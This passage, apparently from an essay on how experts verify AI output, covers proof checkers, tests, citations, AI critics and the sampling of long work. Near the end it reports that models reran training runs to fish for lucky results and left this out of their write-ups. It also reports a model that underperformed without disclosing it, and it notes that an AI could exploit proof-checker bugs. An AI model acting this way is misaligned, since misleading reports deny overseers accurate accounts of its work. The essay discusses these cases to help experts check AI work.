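People treated agreement as evidence that the model was right, and ignored disagreement. Across all the cars, the separate verdicts raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Adding written explanations didn't significantly change the verdicts' effect.

The participants' mistake was understandable, because agreement between two sources usually makes an answer more likely to be right. The researchers had chosen the cars so that it didn't, and they gave no feedback, so participants couldn't learn this. The experiment shows that people can give agreement too much weight, but not that agreement is worthless in a real tool. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share its errors.

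Professionals may do better with separate findings, since a radiologist knows which diseases show up in an image before they affect a blood test. But she would still need to know how much a conflict matters. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate findings only when they conflict, along with what the conflict means for the model's reliability and why the findings differ. A hospital that had measured the model's accuracy in such cases could show the message, "The image suggests a bleed but the blood tests do not. In past cases like this, the model was right 60% of the time."

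### Routine and complex cases

A tool can combine friction with simple advice, because friction changes when the expert sees the advice and simplicity changes how much of it she sees. The tool can ask for her own judgment and then show a single recommendation, as it did for the trainee teachers who answered first. Deciding which cases justify the extra step is harder.

A rough calculation suggests that answering first helps more when the model is less accurate. Suppose that it gains 16 correct answers for every 100 pieces of wrong advice and loses one for every 100 pieces of right advice, as in Yan's experiment, and that it takes 92 extra seconds per case, as in *From Tool to Teammate*. In the hospital's local test, the model was right on 50% of scans after brain surgery and on 83% of other adult scans. For 100 scans after surgery, answering first would produce 50 × 0.16 − 50 × 0.01 = 7.5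 more correct readings, or one for every 20 minutes of extra work. For 100 other adult scans, it would produce 17 × 0.16 − 83 × 0.01 = 1.9, or one for every 80 minutes. Once the model was right about 94% of the time, answering first would no longer improve accuracy.

These figures come from trainee teachers and internists, so a hospital would need to collect its own. But the pattern should hold wherever answering first mainly protects against wrong advice. On routine scans with an accurate model, it is reasonable to show the radiologist one clear answer as soon as she opens the scan. On complex scans, she should record her own reading first, then see one recommendation, with other options a click away. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest a similar display, which gives the most direct advice first and lets the physician explore further. The display should also let the physician enter her own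 plan, since otherwise she can't adapt a weak recommendation.

This division goes beyond what the sepsis experiment tested, because the experiment included no routine cases and didn't ask physicians to answer first. Emergencies are another exception, since there may be no time for a separate first reading of a complex case.

The tool also has to recognise complex cases. Sivaraman and colleagues propose flagging them using measures such as abnormal results in many body systems or plausible treatments that differ widely. Severity alone would be a poor trigger, because the sepsis model kept most of its advantage in the sickest patients. Such a flag would warn the physician that the case is difficult, whereas a traffic light rates a particular piece of advice. The flag would miss some difficult cases, though, and physicians who depend on it might check those less carefully than they would without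 it.

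## Tools that let experts check the answer

For some tasks, an expert can decide whether an AI's answer is right by verification, a check that doesn't depend on trusting the model. If a model answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, an engineer can multiply the two numbers and be certain. This takes one multiplication, whereas finding the factors by trying each prime number in turn would have taken her 23 divisions.

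### When a check can replace trust

Suppose a check passes every right answer and no wrong ones. The model's accuracy then affects only how long the work takes. If a share *p* of the model's answers are right, its attempts are independent and each check takes *c* minutes, then on average

checking time per right answer = *c* / *p*

If checking an answer takes two minutes and the model is right one time in ten, the expert spends an average of 20 minutes checking for each right answer. This saves her time if she would have needed a day to find the answer herself, but not if she would have needed ten minutes.

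Most checks let some wrong answers through. If a check passes all the right answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then

share of passed answers that are wrong = (1 − *p*)*f* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Suppose *f* is 1%. The share of passing answers that are wrong is then 8% if the model is right one time in ten, and 0.1% if it is right nine times in ten. So an expert with a good but imperfect check still needs to know how accurate the model is.

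The table ranks five kinds of work from easiest to hardest to check. The earlier rule for when a check is worth the effort applies to all of them.

| Task | Cost of checking | What the check establishes | What the expert must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Almost no human time | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The statement means what she intended, and the checker works |
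| Code with tests | Low once the tests exist | The code gives the expected results in the cases tried | The other cases, and the expected results themselves |
| Claims with sources | Some reading for each claim | The source exists and supports the claim | The source is right, and the tool left out nothing important |
| Diagnosis | Often close to the cost of making the diagnosis | The signs are present, or a further test is positive | The signs point to this disease, and the test is accurate |
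| Long-range forecast | Impossible until the outcome is known | The data and arithmetic are right | The assumptions about the future |

Most evidence about what AI agents can do comes from the top of this table. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evaluations use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify. An expert who reads that agents now do well on such tasks learns little about how far to trust a forecast.

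### Machine-checked proofs

In ordinary mathematics, checking a proof is slow work for specialists. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's account of efforts to formalise it. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean, so that a program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes a model's invented reasoning harmless, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

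The checker saves experts the most reading when a proof is very long. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. With the checker, a mathematician only has to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

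She can't skip that part, because the checker doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses what she meant. Suppose a model proves that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement too, so the statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A formula copied from a textbook may also mean something different in Lean, because 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

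The checker could also be faulty. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past one, since the checker is a small program that people have verified. Aaronson is more cautious. Bugs in Lean's core have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such weaknesses today. But he notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have needed retraction. On that record, a mathematician has more reason to worry about the statement than about the checker.

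Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, which a certificate doesn't explain. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) solved a problem that had been open for decades. Its algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the network's size. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that AI generated the main ideas. The researchers verified the work carefully, then simplified and clarified it. The simpler version is also easier for the next reader to check.

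An engineer who wants only one network has an easier job than someone checking the theorem, which covers every network and so needs a proof. Suppose a model proposes a set of cables that connects all the towns in a region without loops. For each possible cable the model left out, she compares its cost with that of the most expensive cable on the proposed route between the same two towns. If no omitted cable is cheaper than the one it is compared with, the network is the cheapest possible, however the model found it.

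### Proofs about software

Programmers can use proof checkers too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved, in about 180 million lines of proofs, that no input of up to 64 MB could make the test programs crash. The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

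Fuzzing misses bugs because it can try so few of the possible inputs, whereas a proof covers them all. A one-kilobyte file can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, so trying a billion of them covers practically none.

But these proofs don't show that a library is secure in general, because they apply only to test programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. A company that runs the library on another type of processor, or uses its functions in ways the test programs don't, has no proof for its own case. A program can also run without crashing and still give the wrong answer.

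In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of a software toolkit. The exercise produced 16 sets of proposed fixes for bugs and timing faults. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such an exercise proves the code correct, because a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. If the formal model misdescribes the code, the proof can be valid while the code fails. Tolmach and Klaus write for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty. They are still right that, as proofs become easier to produce, more of the expert's work lies in deciding what to prove.

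### Code with tests

Most software has only tests. A typical test runs the program on one input and compares the output with an expected result. Suppose a billing program should give a discount on orders over €100, and the tests try orders of €50 and €200. The program can pass both and still wrongly discount an order of exactly €100. If a model wrote both the program and the tests, it may have treated "over" as "at least" in both, in which case even a test at €100 would pass. An expert can avoid this by writing down some of the expected results before she looks at the code.

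Property-based testing checks whether a program follows a general rule across many inputs. For example, converting a file to another format and back should return the original file. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that infers such rules from the code and tests them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, which scientists use widely. The researchers validated the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them to the developers. This step matters because a failed test can also mean that the agent inferred the wrong rule.

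The hardest bugs to catch this way are logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. For example, a program may run smoothly while sending an invoice to the wrong client. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The paper tests four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best. Someone still has to confirm that the behaviour is wrong, which may require an accountant if the bug involves a billing rule.

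### Claims with sources

A citation gives the expert something to check, but checking it properly takes several steps. Suppose a legal research tool cites a case for the rule that a landlord must return a deposit within 30 days. The lawyer needs to know whether the case exists, whether it supports the rule, and whether a later case or statute has changed the law. She can find out in seconds whether the case exists, but she has to read to answer the other two questions.

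Tools that search a legal database before answering should invent fewer cases, but they can still cite a real case for a rule it doesn't contain. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several commercial tools of this kind in 2024 and found false or unsupported statements in a sizeable minority of answers. Those tools have since changed, so a law firm should test the one it uses now. It could take 100 citations from its recent work and count separately those that don't exist, don't support the claim or are out of date. Software can catch most citations that don't exist by looking them up, but a lawyer has to read the case to tell whether it supports the claim.

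Citations help only people who open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to sources. Its own study put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's answer. The 208 participants, who were online workers and not professional fact-checkers, each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents for each claim, and had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

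All participants saw the verdict with a certainty figure. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

People who saw explanations read less of the evidence, but the type of explanation did not significantly affect which verdicts they used. Across all groups, participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. Participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence more.

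The experiment by Warren and colleagues shows that people will read sources when doing so takes one click, and that they could then tell many of the right verdicts from the wrong ones, though they still used more than a third of the wrong ones. It can't establish their conclusion that accessible evidence has powerful effects on decisions, because every participant had the evidence. Choosing more research was also easier than giving their own verdict, since nobody had to do the research.

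In the pilot sessions, people had unlimited time and were asked whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then added the time limit and changed the question. But ignoring the AI was sensible, because with only two documents to read, people could judge the claim themselves about as fast as they could check the AI's verdict. A lawyer gains much more when a tool picks out the two relevant pages from 2,000. She can check those two pages quickly, but she has to trust that nothing in the other 1,998 contradicts them.

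The researchers also hid the documents' sources so that participants' opinions of particular sources wouldn't affect the results. Several participants found it hard to trust the evidence without knowing its source, and some took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. A tool for professionals should therefore name the source beside the passage, since lawyers and doctors can often judge a source better than they can judge an isolated quotation.

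### Diagnoses and forecasts

As with the skin lesion, checking the facts behind a diagnosis seldom settles it. Suppose the radiologist thinks there is a 60% chance that the bright spot is a bleed, as the model suggests, and measures its density. If 90% of bleeds and 30% of calcium deposits have a density in the measured range, the chance of a bleed rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%

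This check is quick and useful, but it leaves nearly one chance in five that the model is wrong. A later scan might show whether it is, though a patient with a bleed may need treatment before then.

Forecasts are harder still to check. Nobody can check a forecast for 2036 until 2036, and even then one outcome proves little. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. It takes at least 80 outcomes to tell with any confidence whether 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time or only 60%. Testing a model on past events is faster, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training.

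An expert can still check parts of a forecast. An engineer who receives a 50-year maintenance forecast for a bridge can compare its starting figures with the latest inspection, redo the arithmetic and see how much the cost changes if traffic grows twice as fast. If a small change in one assumption doubles the cost, she knows the forecast depends heavily on it. She still has to judge for herself how much traffic to expect.

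### AI critics

An AI critic is a model used to find faults in an answer. It reduces the work of checking when its criticisms are easy to confirm. If a critic reports that a program crashes on an empty file, a programmer can run it on an empty file and see, without having to trust the critic. But if the critic reports no faults, she has to trust that it didn't miss any.

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tested a model they had trained to criticise code. Paid reviewers who used it caught more bugs than reviewers working alone, because the model found bugs that people missed. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself, because they filtered out some of its mistakes.

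More recent figures come from computer security. In an update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 suspected flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62%) as high or critical. About 9% of the assessed warnings were therefore false, and another 28% described a real flaw but overstated its severity. A developer could reasonably investigate every such warning but should not rely on the model's severity ratings to decide which to fix first. The figures don't show how many flaws the model missed, or whether security experts would have found more or fewer without it.

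People also have to fix the faults that a critic finds. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or 12%. Developers may have had little time to deal with the latest reports, but if a critic finds faults faster than people can fix them, experts will have a growing list to sort.

Like any second model, a critic may make the same errors as the first. Suppose a structural calculation has 100 steps, 5 of them wrong, and a critic flags 4 of the wrong steps and 10 of the right ones. The engineer can find four errors by checking 14 steps instead of 100. But if the fifth error occurs because both models get the same clause of the building code wrong, asking the critic again won't reveal it. She is more likely to find it with a different kind of check, such as reading the clause herself or running a simulation.

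### Work too long to check in full

An expert who receives a month's worth of work from a model takes a risk by relying on the model's own summary. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) shows why with a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method for training language models. The researchers compared the models' methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. At a comparable running time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the paper's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

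The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing methods the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked them sentence by sentence could therefore have missed these omissions.

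Rerunning a method and reporting only the best run can greatly inflate its score. If the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will on average be about 3 points above the method's true average, purely by luck. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the method first, then running it several more times with new random settings and reporting the average of the new runs. They need to test the older method the same way for the comparison to be fair.

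In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. A finished report is therefore weak evidence that the model did the work as well as it could. The expert also needs a list of everything the model tried, preferably one that the system records automatically, so that it doesn't depend on what the model includes.

She can then check a sample. Suppose a legal report has 200 citations and a lawyer checks 30 at random without finding a mistake. If 17 of the 200 were wrong, her sample would miss all of them only about one time in 18, so fewer than 17 are probably wrong. That may be good enough for a background survey. But a single wrong citation might be enough to lose a case, and her sample had only a 15% chance of including it. She should first check every citation the conclusion depends on, then sample the rest at random.

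Sampling works badly for a chain of reasoning, where one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. If a calculation has 50 steps and each is independently right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right only 61% of the time. If the expert checks 25 of the steps and corrects any errors, this rises to 78%. She may do better with checks that test many steps at once. For example, an engineer checking a model's formula for how far a beam bends under a weight at its free end knows that doubling the length should multiply the bending by eight. If the formula multiplies it by four, the model made a mistake somewhere. Even if the formula passes this test, the model could still have used the wrong weight.

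Reproducing a result is the most thorough check and usually takes the most work. Rerunning a model's program on the same data shows whether the reported figure came from that program, but it repeats any error in the program or the data. A colleague who writes a new analysis from the original question, without seeing the model's version, will catch more errors. This can take nearly as much work as doing the task without AI, so it makes sense mainly for the few results on which a decision depends.
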